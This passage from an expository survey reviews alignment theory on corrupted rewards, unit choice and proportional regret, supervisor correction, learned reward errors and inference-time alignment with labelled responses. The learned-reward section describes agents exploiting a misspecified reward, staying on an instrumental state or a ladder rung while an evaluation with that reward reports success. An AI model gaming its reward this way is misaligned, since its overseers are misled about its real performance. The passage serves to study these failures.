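so one of them is at least (M − m)/2. The theorem follows by choosing the world in which M − m is largest.

The factor of 1/2 can understate the problem. Suppose the agent can move to any of ten states at each step, and it always sees a reward of 0. One of the ten states might have a true reward of 1 and the others 0. The agent spends at most a tenth of its time in some state, and if that state is the one with reward 1, the agent loses at least 0.9 per step on average.

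Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that most states have a reasonably high true reward. Even so, they construct a class of problems in which a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise the true reward has a worst-case regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the regret per step is again 0.9.

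In the construction, at most two states are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best under its posterior. Another world in the class produces the same observations, but its true reward is lowest in that state and 1 in the state that looked worst. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so in the second one it stays in the lowest-reward state forever.

This result concerns the worst world in the class, and the Bayesian agent's average regret over its prior could be small if such worlds are improbable. The worst case matters to a designer who does not trust the prior, and a much simpler agent does better there. The assumption about high rewards implies that ten possibly corrupt states have true rewards averaging at least 0.55. An agent that ignores its observations and visits the ten states equally often therefore loses at most 0.45 per step, half as much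 as the Bayesian agent in its worst case.

The agent can do far better if it gets information about a state while it is somewhere else, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. A robot in the shower learns about the value of showering only from a sensor that the shower has damaged, but a person in another room could tell it the truth. If at most q states distort the reports the agent receives there, it can learn a state's true reward from reports received in more than 2q states, because the majority must be right. Reports from a single state known not to distort them are also enough. If one of these conditions holds for every state, and the agent can get from any state to any other, it can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time, and the Bayesian agent's regret is sublinear.

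The smallest example has two states, at most one of them corrupt, and each state's true reward is 0 or 1. If the reports in both states agree that the rewards are 0 and 1, they must be correct, since both states would have to be corrupt for the same report to be false. An agent that sees only the reward of the state it is in can't draw this conclusion from the same two numbers, because the true rewards could also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

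Queries in the bandit alignment problem are decoupled, because the agent can ask about an arm without pulling it. This protects the agent against an arm that interferes with the reports, but not against a person who makes the same mistake wherever the agent asks. For example, if a person takes 1 to mean "no", their wrong answers would win every majority vote. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumption suits faulty sensors better than irrational people. An outside evaluator can take the same precaution by collecting reports where the agent can't influence them.

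### The units of reward

Even a perfectly known reward function has arbitrary units. Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that a policy with a regret of 1 under a reward function R has a regret of 10 under 10R, although both functions have the same optimal policies. For a single objective, this rescaling is harmless because it changes neither the ranking of agents nor whether their regret is sublinear. The choice of units matters when somebody adds or compares regret across several people, or across several objectives that one person might have.

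Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two objectives is right and can't find out. Under the first, arm 1 earns 1 and arm 2 earns 0. Under the second, arm 1 earns 0 and arm 2 earns 10. To minimise its worst-case regret, the agent should pull arm 2 in 10/11 of all steps, which makes its regret per step 10/11 under both objectives. If the designer had written the second objective with a 1 instead of the 10, the agent should pull each arm half the time. The designer therefore needs a reason for the 10, such as evidence that the second objective involves more important outcomes.

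In the bandit alignment problem, the reward of −1 for a query helps fix the scale, because it sets how much a query matters relative to a good or bad pull. In the earlier example, an agent that learned everything from one query needed 17 further steps to overtake an agent that never asks. If every pull counts ten times as much while the query still earns −1, the agent needs only 7 further steps. If the query's reward is multiplied by ten too, the number stays at 17.

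One way to remove the units is to divide regret by the best achievable reward. This *relative regret* has a different defect, because it depends on where the zero is. If the best policy earns 0.6 and the agent earns 0.5, the relative regret is about 17%. Adding 100 to every reward reduces it to 0.1%, though nothing about the problem has changed. Turner therefore proposes *proportional regret*,

(best − achieved) / (best − worst),

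where "best" and "worst" are the values of the best and worst policies. It lies between 0 and 1, and neither multiplying all rewards by a positive number nor adding a constant to them affects it.

The repair solves the problem with units, but the result now depends on the worst available policy. Suppose two arms have means of 0.7 and 0.5, and an agent pulls each half the time. It earns 0.6 per step, so its proportional regret is 1/2 if pulling arms is all it can do. Now suppose the agent could also make a query that earns −1, but never does. Always querying becomes the worst policy, and the agent's proportional regret falls to 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06, even though its behavior hasn't changed. If the query earns −10, proportional regret falls to about 0.009.

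Proportional regret can also make a small loss look large. If the arms have means of 0.501 and 0.5, an agent that always pulls the worse one has the maximum proportional regret of 1 but loses only 0.001 per step on average. When the measure is used across people, it gives the same weight to someone who hardly cares which arm the agent pulls as to someone who cares a lot. That may be fair, but it is a judgement about how to compare people that can't be derived mathematically.

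Turner also proves a lower bound of 1/2 for proportional regret, similar to the one for corrupted rewards. It applies if the possible reward functions include some R and its negative, and the agent can't learn which is right. Negating the reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy with a proportional regret of 0.3 under R has 0.7 under −R.

The bound no longer applies if a supervisor can later correct the agent. Suppose the supervisor gives the agent the right policy after t steps, and the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps. With discounted reward, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ. For t + k = 100, this is 0.63 if γ = 0.99 and 0.095 if γ = 0.999. Early losses don't affect the long-run average, so under that criterion the regret is zero if every state can be reached from every other. These results require a supervisor who knows the true reward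 and can install any policy, which Turner calls optimistic. The correction may be useless if the agent has already made a choice it can't reverse.

### A learned reward that is nearly right

If nobody records the reward, a designer can estimate a reward function from people's choices and use it both to train the agent and to score it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a small error in this estimate leads to the worst possible long-run average reward.

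The example has three states. The *common* state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with probability ε at each step and arrives at an *instrumental* state, which has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the *terminal* state, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. The instrumental state is worth visiting only because it leads to the terminal one.

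The best policy always moves on, and its long-run average reward is

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.186. Suppose the learned reward is correct in the common and terminal states but gives the instrumental state 1 instead of −1. The policy that is best under the true reward averages about 0.206 under the learned reward, since the agent spends 98% of its time in the common state. Staying in the instrumental state averages 1, so an agent that maximises the learned reward goes there and stays, and its true average reward is −1. Staying in the common state would have averaged 0. No policy does worse than −1, so the agent's proportional regret is 1.

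A test of the learned reward on ordinary data could easily miss this error. Under the best policy, the agent is in the instrumental state on about 1% of steps, so the average size of the error is only about 0.02 per step. Somebody who evaluated the trained agent with the learned reward would find an average reward of 1 per step and conclude that it was doing better than the best policy.

The damage depends on the environment as well as the error. If ε is 1/15 instead of 0.01, the agent can reach the terminal state more often. Under the same learned reward, the best policy then averages about 1.24, more than the 1 from staying, so the agent chooses it and the error does no harm. With these rewards, the outcome changes at ε = 1/19.

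If the learned reward is within δ of the true reward in every state, the average reward it predicts for any policy is also within δ of the true average, so the policy that looks best earns at most 2δ less per step than the best policy. In the example, δ is 2, which is small compared with the reward of 20 in the terminal state but large compared with the average of 0.186 that the best policy can earn. To get a guarantee, a designer has to compare the error with achievable averages and check it in states that the current agent rarely visits.

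Marklund and colleagues also explain how such errors arise. They assume that people judge a step by its reward plus the bias of the next state, which is how much that state adds to later rewards. But a common method of reward learning assumes that people consider only the rewards within the short sequences they compare. If people compare single steps from the same state, and these comparisons link all the states, then even with unlimited data the method learns the bias and treats it as the reward.

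In the example, if we set the bias of the common state to 0, the bias of the instrumental state is about 18.6 and that of the terminal state about 19.8. A method that mistakes these numbers for rewards makes the instrumental state look almost as good as the terminal one, so the agent stays in the instrumental state. More comparisons would only bring the estimate closer to the wrong function. With these values of M and ε, the agent stays even if the learned reward gives a weight of 93% to the true reward and only 7% to the bias.

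The example is deliberately simple, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to later work. They expect trouble when high-reward states are hard to revisit and the low-reward states that lead to them are easy to revisit. They cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

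### What labelled examples can settle

People can sometimes label the agent's past results as good or bad, and the agent then has to generalize from these labels to new cases. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* when this is possible for a system that generates several responses to a request and picks one. The reward of a response is 1 if it is good and 0 otherwise. The learner knows only that the reward function belongs to a given class. It trains on requests that each come with several responses, labeled good or bad.

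Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can make its error rate arbitrarily low, given enough data and enough responses to choose from, exactly when the class of reward functions has a finite *alignment dimension*. The class *shatters* a set of d pairs of responses, each pair with its own request, if, for every way of choosing a winner in each pair, it contains a reward function that makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs.

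For example, suppose a response is good if it is shorter than some unknown limit. A longer response can never be good when a shorter one is bad, so the class does not shatter even one pair, and its dimension is 0. The learner needs no labels, because it can always pick the shortest response. If good responses might instead be those longer than some limit, the dimension is 1, and the learner needs labels to tell which kind of rule applies. If any response to any of infinitely many requests could be good or bad independently of the rest, the dimension is infinite, and labels for past requests don't help the learner with new ones.

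The learner also needs a good response among its candidates. If each has at least a 10% chance of being good, 47 candidates are enough to include a good one with 99% probability.

In this model, the error rate on new requests measures performance directly, because it is the probability that the chosen response earns 0. An evaluator can estimate it from a fresh sample of labelled requests without knowing the reward function. Both the theorem and the estimate require correct labels, so an evaluator could not use either to detect that the person supplying the labels had taken 1 to mean "no".
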